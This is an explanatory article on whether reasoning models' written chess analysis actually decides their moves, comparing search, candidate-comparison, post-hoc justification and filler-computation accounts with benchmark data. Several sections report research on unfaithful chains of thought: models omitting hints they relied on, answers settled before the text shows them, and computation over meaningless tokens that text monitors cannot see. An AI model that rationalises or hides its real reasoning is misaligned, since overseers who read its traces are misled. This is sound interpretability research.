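# Written look-ahead in reasoning models that play chess

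## How chess engines search and how reasoning models write out lines

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long text before it answers. Examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1. When choosing a chess move, such a model often writes out possible moves, the opponent's replies and an assessment of the resulting positions. This written look-ahead resembles the search that chess programs carry out, but it may or may not determine the model's move, which could instead come from elsewhere in the model's computation. Chess is convenient for studying this question because anyone can use a chess program, which plays far better than any human, to check whether each written move is legal and how good it is.

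### Boards and moves as text

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) packs a chess position into one line of text. It goes through the board rank by rank, from the eighth rank (Black's home side) down to the first, with a slash between ranks. Capital letters stand for white pieces and small letters for black ones: K for king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn. A digit counts empty squares in a row. A full record also gives the side to move, castling rights and some counters. One position will serve as the example throughout:

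`3r2k1/5ppp/8/4n3/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1`, White to move.

```
8  . . . r . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . n . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The white rook on e1 attacks the black knight on e5, and no black piece defends it.

Human players write a rook's capture on e5 as Rxe5, and they add + for check and # for checkmate. Chess programs mostly use the format of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), the protocol that connects them to other software. This format gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches, so Rxe5 becomes e1e5 if the rook starts on e1. A ply is a single move by one player, so a white move and the black reply make two plies. A candidate move is a legal move that the player is considering, and a line is a sequence of future moves by both sides that starts with a candidate.

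### Scoring a position

A static evaluation is a score that a player or program gives to a position without considering further moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, based his on the traditional piece values: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. He subtracted Black's total from White's and added small terms for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side has. On material alone, White has 8 points in the example position (a rook and three pawns) and Black has 11, so the score is −3. Programs usually give this score in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns, which makes it −300.

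Modern engines rely less on counting pieces than older ones did. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, now scale its scores so that an advantage of 1.0 "pawn" means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. At 0.0, both sides have equal chances, and nearly every such game between engines ends in a draw.

### Minimax and myopic choice on one position

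The simplest way to use a static evaluation is to try each legal move, score the position right after it and play the move with the highest score. Shannon described this strategy as operating one move deep. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the smaller board game four-in-a-row, calls it myopic. In the example, White has 17 legal moves. A myopic strategy plays Rxe5, because it wins the knight and brings the material to 0, while the other 16 moves, including the quiet pawn move h3, leave it at −3.

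Taking the knight loses the game. Black replies Rd1+, and the white king cannot move because the black rook covers f1 and h1 and White's own pawns occupy f2, g2 and h2. White's only legal move is to block the check by bringing the rook back to e1. Black then captures it with Rxe1#, which is checkmate four plies after the position on the board.

To find this out a program has to score the ends of lines and carry the scores back to the candidates, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. That is minimax backup. Write $h(s)$ for the static evaluation of a position $s$, and $s'$ for the positions one ply later. With scores from White's point of view, the value of a position is

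$$V(s)=\begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the line ends at } s\\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if White is to move at } s\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if Black is to move at } s\end{cases}$$

The myopic rule sets $V(s_i)=h(s_i)$ for the position $s_i$ that follows candidate move $i$, and ignores later moves. Being checkmated must score worse than any loss of material, so Shannon gave the king a value of 200. The tree below uses the same value.

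```
White to move                            minimax: -3, play h3
|
+-- Rxe5    static score  0              minimax: -200
|     +-- Rd1+   Re1 (forced)   Rxe1#    -200
|     +-- h6                                0
|
+-- h3      static score -3              minimax: -3
      +-- Nc6                              -3
      +-- h6     Rxe5                       0
```

The search scores the tree from right to left. After Rxe5, Black can mate or play an idle pawn move, and picks the mate because its score, −200, is lower. After h3, Black can rescue the knight or leave it hanging, and again picks the lower score, −3. White then chooses h3, because −3 is higher than −200. The tree leaves out most of the legal moves, but they don't change the choice, because one mating reply is enough to rule out Rxe5 and Black has no forced mate after h3, which gives the king a square on h2. White is a knight down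 and probably losing, but the game continues.

Material stays level after Rxe5 until the fourth ply, so a search that stopped at one, two or three plies would still take the knight. Shannon gave a related warning that a static score is meaningful only in a quiet position, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is a queen ahead for exactly one ply. He proposed following captures and checks until the position settles, and only then scoring it.

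How bad is Rxe5, in the terms that chess sites use? Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, a benchmark in which language models play full games, grade moves with the formula of the site Lichess, which converts centipawns into a winning chance:

$$\text{Win\%}=50+50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\cdot\,\text{centipawns}}}-1\right)$$

A move is a blunder if it lowers this figure by at least 30 points, a mistake if it lowers it by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if it lowers it by at least 10. A score of −300 corresponds to about 25%, so if mate counts as 0%, Rxe5 lowers the figure by about 25 points and ranks only as a mistake, although it ends the game. A player who is already losing has few points left to lose, so a low blunder rate is weaker evidence of good play when many of the positions were bad to begin with.

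### What engines do with the tree

Chess has too many variations to search to the end. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each white move and reply, and about $10^{120}$ variations over a 40-move game. He proposed that a good program should search forcing moves deeply and skip most others, and engines have since taken a similar approach. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, discarding branches that look poor and extending important ones such as checks. Its developers estimate that version 15.1 searches an average of around 1.5 moves per ply at high depths. Because it searches selectively, Stockfish sometimes misses a short mate that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth.

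*Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021), a tutorial for programmers, shows the engine's final output for an endgame with Black to move. After searching 143,187 positions in 40 milliseconds, Stockfish reports mate in three with the line `f4g3 e6e4 d2d1 e4e1 d1e1`. As in the example, the white rook captures on the e-file, the black rook checks on d1, the white rook drops back to e1, and the black rook takes it with mate. A line in which both sides play the moves the analysis rates best is called the principal variation, and its first move is the one the engine recommends. Whether the move depends on the line is a question for language models but not for Stockfish, which produces both in a single calculation.

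### Elo

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R_{\text{opp}}$ has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opp}}-R)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives $1/(1+10^{-1})$, about 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of players it came from. A rating from one website or set of engines does not carry over to another.

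Kolasani and colleagues rate language models by playing them against an engine, Dragon 1, at skill levels whose ratings on the chess.com scale they treat as fixed. They then find the rating at which a model's expected total score equals its actual total. With only 30 games against an equally strong opponent, their standard error formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 124 points either way, so a 50-point gap between two models with that many games could be due to chance.

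### How a language model produces a move

A language model generates text one token at a time, without a separate search program. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one and appends it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. The model produces the string e1e5 this way too, in one or a few tokens.

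In single-pass play, the model outputs a move without writing any reasoning first, so any calculation has to happen inside the network while it produces the move's few tokens. A reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which becomes input for every later token. A line it writes out can therefore influence the move, but isn't guaranteed to.

The text a reasoning model writes before its answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A developer's post of August 2026, *what is reasoning*, describes the format used by gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). One marker opens the analysis and another opens the final answer. The model generates both as ordinary text, which software then sorts into separate streams. Kolasani and colleagues class a model as "reasoning-enhanced" if it has this separate space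 for thinking. Many of these models also have a reasoning-effort setting, typically low, medium or high, which governs how much they write. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that reasoning tokens help a model plan and inspect alternatives, but the presence of many alternatives in a trace does not establish that writing them helped.

Two traces on the example position, both invented, show why. Here is one.

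> The knight on e5 has no defender, so Rxe5 wins it and evens the material. But then Black plays Rd1+. The king can't go to f1 or h1, and my own pawns are on f2, g2 and h2, so Re1 is forced, and Rxe1 is mate. So Rxe5 loses. The king needs an escape square first, so I play h3. Black saves the knight, maybe with Nc6, and I'm a knight down but still playing. Answer: h2h3.

The other begins with the same words and ends differently.

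> ...So Re1 is forced, and Rxe1 is mate. Hmm. But the knight is free and White needs the material back. Taking it is the natural move here. Answer: e1e5.

Both traces contain the full refutation of Rxe5, correct to the fourth ply. The move chosen in the first trace is consistent with that refutation, but the move chosen in the second is the one a player would pick by ignoring the last three plies.

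Chen and colleagues convert such prose into a tree by having a second language model, GPT-5, list every move explicitly considered in the trace, with candidates at depth 1, the replies to each at depth 2, and so on. GPT-5 is instructed to add nothing of its own. Applied to the two traces above, this method would produce the same four-ply branch under Rxe5 both times, so distinguishing them requires looking at the choice of move as well as the depth of the written tree.

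Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models. Shannon reports an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to analyse positions aloud. One master went through sixteen variations and 44 positions in all, with the longest variation reaching nine plies. The record shows how many variations a player mentions and how deep they go, but not whether the player would have chosen the same move without them.

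### Three questions that people run together

To test whether writing helps a model play better, researchers can vary how much one model writes, either by changing the reasoning effort or by demanding the move at once, and compare the quality of play. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one isolates the effect of writing less well, because the two also differ in training.

The written lines are correct if, when the moves are replayed on a board, each move is legal in the position reached, the pieces are where the text puts them, and the final verdict agrees with an engine's. Both invented traces meet these conditions. A trace in which White answers Rd1+ with Kh2 would fail because a white pawn stands on h2.

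A written explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the choice. If it justifies a move that was settled without it, it is a rationalisation. Reading a trace is not enough to tell which it is. The first trace above looks faithful, but the same model might still play h3 if the whole passage about Rd1+ were deleted. In the second, the move seems to go against the analysis, but the remark that the knight is free may have determined the move, and because the software draws tokens at random, a single odd ending may be an accident. The direct test is to change the text, for instance by cutting out the mate, have the model continue from the altered version many times, and see whether the moves change.

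Whether a model's written lines are correct, whether its moves depend on them, and whether it plays better when it writes more are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. Suppose a trace rejects Rxe5 because a black pawn on d6 would recapture, but there is no pawn on d6. The model then plays h3, which is a good move. Its choice may still depend entirely on the false line. Or suppose a model plays better the more it writes, but removing any particular line doesn't change its moves. The improvement then came from something other than those lines, perhaps the extra computation that extra tokens allow or just the listing of candidate moves. All three kinds of evidence are needed to determine whether the text works as a search, a shallow comparison, a justification or simply time to compute.

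### Which traces researchers can read

Answering the first question requires only the moves, but answering the other two requires the text, which outsiders don't have for most of the best-known models.

Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, the larger Qwen3 models and gpt-oss show their full traces, but most proprietary models do not. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers how to pass on the raw text from the open-weight models and notes that the models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer this for now. Anthropic states in its documentation that the visible thinking of its Claude models is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and a setting can hide even the summary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, still returned its full thinking text.

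For this purpose, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning. A fair summary of the first invented trace could be "Considered taking the knight, but made room for the king first", which contains no line to check. An experimenter also can't edit the reasoning behind a summary. Anthropic's interface gives customers the full reasoning, but it is encrypted and meant to be sent back unchanged.

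Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but could analyze the reasoning of only the 14 whose complete traces they could get. They used four-in-a-row because it is less common than chess in training text, where chess appears so often that a model may produce a good move from memory, without planning. The strongest measurements of chess play tend to concern models whose traces are closed, such as o3, while the closest study of traces tends to concern open-weight models, sometimes in other games, so a finding about how DeepSeek-R1 uses its written lines may not hold for o3.

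## Four accounts of what the written lines do

Suppose a reasoning model writes out Rxe5 Rd1+ Re1 Rxe1# in the example position and then plays h3. There are four accounts of what the writing contributed. On the search account, the model works out its move from the lines, roughly as an engine does. On the comparison account, it uses the text to list and compare candidate moves, but ignores most of what it wrote about later plies. On the justification account, the model chose the move by pattern recognition before it began writing, and the text is a justification for that choice. On the computation account, the extra tokens let the network do more computation, and their wording hardly matters.

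### The text as a search

The argument for the search account starts from a limit on what a network can do before it writes anything. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token passes up through the stack once, and at each layer it can use what the layer below produced for earlier tokens. Large models have around a hundred layers. A calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit within those layers, however hard the position is. Once the model writes a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can continue for another hundred layers.

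Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, liken a written token to recurrent state, which stores a network's result for use at the next step. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, roughly those solvable by a circuit whose width, but not depth, can grow with the size of the input. They prove that a number of written steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little. Steps in proportion to the input length let a transformer simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates its state after each. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a similar proof and experiments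 in which written steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for networks with few layers.

Following chess moves is a serial task too. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) defines the task as computing the final position from a starting position and a list of moves in UCI format. It proves that the task is complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ by encoding the shuffling of five objects as chess moves. Most theorists believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow move lists of every length in a single pass.

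This proves less about real games than it might seem to, because it concerns lists that grow without limit, while the line in the example has four plies. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers only on move sequences and found that, with enough data and access to the whole game, they learned to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy. A written move is also an incomplete form of memory, because it records which piece moved but the model must still compute where everything else stands. A trace that lists ten moves in a row leaves the model with the same tracking problem as before, whereas a remark like "my own pawns are on f2, g2 and h2" stores part of the position itself.

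The memory argument is more convincing for branches than for single lines. Shannon estimated that even one move and its reply allow about a thousand possibilities, and the network has to retain its evaluation of one branch while it processes the next. If the trace contains the words "so Rxe5 loses", the network can use that evaluation when generating any later token.

Training gives a further reason to expect search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about chess, describes reasoning as self-guided search that makes a task more tractable. Such search should make the right answer more likely than if the model answered at once. In a typical reinforcement learning set-up, the model writes several traces for one position, an engine grades the moves they end in, and training makes the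 better-graded traces more likely. If writing out Rd1+ stops the model from taking the knight, traces that include it will score higher on average, and the model should come to write such lines more often.

The weak point of this account is that training can preserve text that does nothing. Many training methods apply the same reward to the whole trace, so they reinforce the line that led to the move along with any paragraphs that had no effect on it. Such training should still eliminate text that leads to bad moves.

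According to Chen and colleagues, those who think that reasoning models plan mostly cite results in competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games, including those in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's own reports. These results show that the models solve problems that seem to need planning, but not whether the written lines helped solve them.

### A comparison of candidates

Chen and colleagues defend the comparison account for four-in-a-row. They found that a myopic rule predicted the models' moves better than minimax over the full written tree did, and that deleting the deeper plies from traces rarely changed the move.

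Writing still matters on this account because it determines which moves the model compares. A rule given the candidates a model had listed predicted its choice better than a rule that scored every legal move. The advantage was largest for models that listed only a few candidates, for which proposing them was most of the decision.

Search and myopic choice are the two ends of a scale. Chen and colleagues describe the points in between with a discount rule, which mixes a position's own static score with the value that comes back from later positions:

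$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max_{s'}V(s')$$

The opponent's turns and the ends of lines work as in minimax backup. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives full minimax backup, and $\gamma=0$ gives the myopic rule. In the example tree, the mate score of −200 passes through three backups before it reaches Rxe5, where it counts as $-200\gamma^3$. The value of h3 is −3 for any $\gamma$. White therefore avoids the capture once $200\gamma^3$ exceeds 3, at a $\gamma$ of about 0.25. A model could thus escape this mate by giving its written continuations only about a quarter of full weight at each ply. In four-in-a-row, the fitted values of $\gamma$ were near zero for every model.

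A model may ignore the moves it writes because attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads earlier tokens, cannot gather scores scattered across thousands of words and relate them to the candidate moves. Models may also have learned to react to striking threats without ever comparing the ends of lines. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring deep plies could be sensible for a player who often gets them wrong. If a model gets each ply right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a four-ply line is fully correct about 66% of the time and an eight-ply line about 43%. The model also loses nothing by writing plies it doesn't use, whereas a human who calculates to no purpose loses time and energy.

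The comparison account is hard to refute with good moves alone, because a static evaluation can contain a fair amount of foresight. The evaluation that Chen and colleagues fitted for four-in-a-row counts the opponent's unblocked threes, each of which threatens to win on the next move. A chess player who sees that the white king has no escape square and Black has a rook on an open file can rate Rxe5 lower at a glance. A model that did the same would play h3 and appear to have calculated four plies.

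### A justification of a move already chosen

The best-known evidence for the justification account comes from before reasoning models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted a biasing feature in the worked examples that preceded a question. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the models wrote plausible step-by-step explanations that left the bias out. A chess version might show a model ten solved puzzles in which the solution is always a rook capture. Suppose the model then takes the knight on e5 with its rook and explains that this will even the material, but plays h3 without the puzzles in the prompt. The puzzles decided the move, but the explanation doesn't mention them.

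Later experiments went beyond planted bias in worked examples. Brauer and colleagues report that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found models justifying their answers after the fact on ordinary comparison questions, without artificial bias in the prompt. Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints and checked how often the models that relied on them acknowledged this in their traces. The rate was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings.

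These results show that explanations leave things out, but they don't show that the explanations have no effect on the answer. A planted bias can work through the text by influencing which arguments the model writes down, in which case deleting those arguments would still change the answer.

Evidence about timing bears more directly on whether the model chose its move before writing the lines. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who could decode a model's final answer from its internal activations far earlier in the trace than a monitor reading the text could detect it. If chess worked the same way, h3 could be decoded from the activations while the text was still discussing Rxe5. Even so, the early answer might be only a tentative choice that would change if the lines came out badly.

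The account is worth taking seriously in chess because some networks play well without writing anything, so a model may have a good move available before its trace starts. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that one of their models produced traces that stopped matching its moves after reinforcement learning. Drawing on Turpin and colleagues, they suggest the model may have been rationalising a move it had "already decided".

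Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve and explain endgame puzzles, deleted every mention of a move from the explanations, and asked a model to guess which move each one defended. In pawn endings, the guess was right 55% of the time when the explanation used a theme expected in such endings, such as the opposition (kings facing each other) or a passed pawn, and 26% when it didn't. The share of moves that matched the puzzle's solution hardly differed, at 14% and 11%. In rook endings, guesses were more accurate when the explanation used expected themes, but slightly fewer of the moves were correct. Familiar chess vocabulary was thus more closely related to how well an explanation matched the model's move than to whether that move was correct. This pattern is consistent with rationalisation, but also with a model that reasoned badly in those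 terms and then followed its own reasoning.

Sceptics about planning reach a similar conclusion from the way models generate text. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) take the sceptical position in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. As Chen and colleagues summarise the argument, planning requires systematic search and backtracking, and a system that produces one token after another cannot support either. They also cite benchmark studies in which models failed at multi-step planning and their output looked more like the completion of familiar patterns than planning. Applied to chess, this would mean that the lines in a trace imitate annotated games in the training text, and that the move also comes from patterns.

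The argument is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle. A model cannot erase a token, but it can write that Rxe5 loses and turn to another candidate move. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with suitable weights and enough written steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, which includes searching a tree of modest size and backing up the scores. Their proof uses a slightly idealised architecture and does not show whether training produces such weights, so it does not refute the sceptics' empirical claim about existing models. The sceptics' 2024 paper appeared before o1 and could not take reasoning models into account, so the claim remains open for today's models.

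### Computation whatever the words say

The computation account is based on the same fixed depth as the search account, but its conclusion is different. Each additional token gives the network another column of layers to calculate in, whether the token is a chess move or a full stop. Researchers test this with filler tokens, meaningless symbols that they put between a question and its answer in place of reasoning.

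Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They replaced written reasoning with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest trace they had collected for the question, and found that the dots did not help. To test whether this was a limit of transformers or of the models and tasks that others had tried, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small four-layer transformer on problems of their own in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024).

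One of their tasks, 3SUM, asks whether a list of vectors contains three that add up to zero, digit by digit, ignoring tens:

$$\exists\, x_i, x_j, x_k:\; x_i+x_j+x_k=\mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three entries qualify because their first digits (7+2+1) and their second digits (5+2+3) each add up to a number ending in 0. A written solution can add up every pair of entries and check whether a third completes it. No pair's sum depends on any other, so the network can use each dot to process one pair and process all the pairs in parallel. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, the network reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them.

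Pfau and colleagues note that dots carry no result back to the first layer, so they never take a transformer outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and cannot replace steps that depend on one another. The network also learned to use dots only when its training data included written solutions that split into independent parts. After training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, it gained nothing from dots in eight of nine runs.

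In chess, comparing 17 candidate moves is parallel work, while following one long line is serial. A short search can still be made parallel by using more tokens. Pfau and colleagues note that a problem with $k$ nested quantifiers (for some move, for every reply, for some move after that) can be solved with about $n^k$ filler tokens for an input of length $n$, one for each combination. If the same approach carried over to chess with 30 moves per ply, two plies would take about 900 tokens and four plies about 810,000. Filler tokens could in theory support a shallow search, but a brute-force four-ply search would need far more of them than any trace contains.

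More recent models can use filler without special training for it. Brauer and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of a set of equation systems when it answered at once and 61% with filler. Filler raised Kimi K2's score from 18% to 36%, and that of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model whose normal trace they suppressed, from 31% to 46%. On one of their addition tasks, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did worse. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

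They also looked inside DeepSeek V3 with a logit lens, a method that shows which word a layer's internal state would produce if the calculation stopped there. When the model was given dots, the intermediate values of an equation problem appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when it answered at once, but they were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. To test whether the states at the dots mattered, the researchers copied them from one problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th in the model's ranking for the second, although the model gave that answer in only 6% of cases. So DeepSeek V3 does calculate over meaningless tokens, but it calculates differently when it writes real steps, which counts against the idea that written reasoning is merely longer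 filler.

The gains also vary a lot between models. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 didn't improve significantly on either. Written reasoning helped much more on the same problems. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B still gained when the filler tokens could not attend to the question, so some of the benefit must come from something other than work on the problem. Reinforcement learning made that model strongly favor some kinds of filler but gave it no advantage that lasted at test time.

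None of these experiments used chess. The closest chess evidence is a control in Parfenova's study, in which she gave Qwen2.5-32B positions with explanations written for other puzzles. The correct move was among the model's top three in 42% of positions with no explanation, but in only 26% with a brief mismatched one. With mismatched explanations in the style of a calculation, the share fell from 40% to 22%. Irrelevant chess text therefore made the model worse at finding the correct move, contrary to the simplest form of the computation account. But such text mentions many misleading squares and pieces, and neutral filler might have done better. The account is more plausible if it claims only that text can help when it doesn't distract the model.

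### Mixtures

One model may use its text differently in different positions. When the opponent has just taken a queen and White can take back, the recapture is almost automatic, and any explanation will probably just justify a move already chosen. In the example position, the obvious move loses to a forced line, so writing that line out could change the choice. Baherwani and colleagues attribute a general version of this idea to Korbak and colleagues (2025), who argue that written reasoning may be unfaithful on simple problems, but complex problems often force a model to put its reasoning into words.

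Averages can hide such a mixture. Suppose the deep plies decide the move in half of sharp positions and never in quiet ones. If one position in ten is sharp, deleting the deep plies changes 5% of moves, and a researcher might conclude that they have no effect on the move. On a test set of tactical puzzles, all of them sharp, the same deletion would change 50% of the same model's moves.

The accounts can also apply together in a single trace. A model may find Rxe5 and h3 by pattern recognition, select Rxe5 after a short comparison, and then reverse that choice after writing out one line. The tokens of all three passages also provide extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that a network might use filler to explore several candidate answers internally, in a search that would not appear in the text.

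### What each account predicts

Five tests can help distinguish the accounts. Researchers can have a model write more, put an error into one of its lines, remove the analysis of the move it chose, remove only the deep plies, or replace the whole trace with irrelevant text.

How a test is run affects what its result means. If the model can go on reasoning after a deletion, it may write the missing line again and choose the same move, even though the move depends on the line. Deleting text also shortens the trace, which on the computation account could itself change the move, so the fair comparison is with a deletion of equal length elsewhere. An error is a useful test only if it bears on the choice of move. In the example, a false claim that the white king can escape to f1 after Rd1+ would make Rxe5 look safe, but a false claim about a pawn that plays no part in the line would be a poor test.

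The predictions below are for each account in its pure form. "Deep plies" are those after the candidate and the first reply.

| Test | Search | Comparison of candidates | Justification | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More writing | Better play, most of all where tactics run several plies deep | Better play if the model considers more candidates; little gain from longer lines | Longer explanations, same moves | Better play up to a limit, whatever the added text says |
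| An error in a line | The move changes whenever the error changes which candidate comes out best, at any depth | The move changes only if the error concerns a candidate or the first reply | Same move; the model ignores the error or explains it away | Same move |
| Removal of the chosen move's analysis | The move often changes | The move often changes, because the candidate drops out of the comparison | Same move, perhaps with a new explanation | No more change than after deleting as much text elsewhere |
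| Removal of deep plies only | The move changes where those plies decided it; in the example, Rxe5 returns | Same move | Same move | No more change than after deleting as much text elsewhere |
| Replacement by irrelevant text | Play drops to the single-pass level, or below it if the text distracts | Play drops to the single-pass level, or below it if the text distracts | Same move | Play stays as good as with the original text, if the new text doesn't distract |

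## Whether more written reasoning makes the same model play better

Justification is the only one of the four accounts that predicts the model will play equally well when it writes more. The evidence includes results from closed models such as o3, because the test can be run with only their moves.

### Reasoning models and other models

Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. For every move, the model starts a new conversation, in which it can ask for the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make its move. It doesn't see the earlier moves. It forfeits the game if ten turns of conversation pass without a move, or if it fails three times within one turn to give a valid reply. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw. The score counts a draw as half a win:

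$$\text{score}=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{games}}$$

Among the models that scored above zero, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and the 29 others won 0.7%. The reasoning models forfeited 24.4% of their games, and the others forfeited 71.9%. These averages correspond to scores of 60.5% and 13.0%, a gap of 47.5 percentage points. A forfeit scores half a point less than a draw, so the difference in forfeits accounts for 23.75 percentage points, and this half of the gap reflects how well the models handled the interface.

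The other half reflects how the games went. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which is not a reasoning model, never forfeited. In a larger sample of 60 games against an opponent that moves at random, it reached the move limit 58 times without giving checkmate and lost the other two.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 4,600 tokens per move and was never checkmated, but it won only 7 of its 30 games because it forfeited 18. Kolasani and colleagues then teamed it with other models. A model from the GPT-4.1 family received one proposal from R1 and two from GPT-4.1-mini, then issued the final action. No game ended in a forfeit, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. R1 had apparently been finding reasonable moves but failing to submit them in the required form.

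The averages also leave out 35 models that forfeited every game. One of them, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, wrote about 8,200 tokens per move, more than any other model for which Kolasani and colleagues list a figure.

Even without the forfeits, the two groups would still differ in training, which can matter a lot on its own. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) built *ChessArena*, a testbed in which 13 language models played more than 800 games under four modes of play. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

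### One model at several effort levels

Changing the effort setting changes how much a model writes but leaves the trained network the same. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote an average of 680 tokens per move at low effort and 2,156 at medium. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish to grade its moves against the random player. Between the two settings, its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, its mistake rate fell from 3.5% to 1.1%, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The model never forfeited to the random player at any effort level, so better handling of the interface can't explain the improvement.

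The table gives scores against the random player and against the engine Dragon 1 at its lowest skill, about 250 Elo on the chess.com scale. The number of games is in brackets, and a dash means Kolasani and colleagues list no figure.

| Model | Effort | Tokens per move | Score against random moves | Score against Dragon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | low | 680 | 70.9% (74) | 30.3% (33) |
| o4-mini | medium | 2,156 | 84.3% (159) | 53.8% (40) |
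| o4-mini | high | 5,695 | 96.1% (38) | 61.1% (27) |
| o3-mini | low | 670 | 37.5% (56) | 10.6% (33) |
| o3-mini | medium | 2,338 | 67.0% (44) | 39.5% (38) |
| o3-mini | high | – | – | 67.7% (31) |
| o1 | low | 1,639 | 78.7% (47) | – |
| o1 | medium | 3,309 | 91.2% (40) | – |
| o3 | low | 1,928 | 96.3% (41) | 81.8% (33) |
| o3 | medium | 5,040 | 100% (48) | – |
| Grok 3 Mini | low | – | 58.7% (52) | – |
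| Grok 3 Mini | high | – | 86.4% (44) | 51.5% (33) |

Every step up in effort raised the score. For o4-mini against the random player, each step added 12 or 13 points, about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Dragon samples are smaller, and the step from low to medium is about two standard errors. The step from medium to high could easily be due to chance.

At low effort, o4-mini mostly lost points by failing to finish off an opponent who posed no threat. It reached the move limit in 28% of games, and another 18% ended in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. At high effort, no game reached the limit and only 5% ended in stalemate. Avoiding stalemate requires looking only one ply past the candidate move, to see whether the opponent can still move. Some of the gain from more writing may therefore come from very short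 look-ahead, and these games provide little evidence about the long lines that the search account mainly concerns.

Part of o3-mini's gain again came from handling the interface better. Its forfeits fell from 16 of 56 games at low effort to 1 of 44 at medium, which accounts for about 13 of the 29.5 points it gained.

With thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 2 of 42 games against an opponent that played random moves, was checkmated in 5 and forfeited another 5. With thinking switched on, it won 9 of 37 and lost none, while using only about 670 tokens per move, up from about 260.

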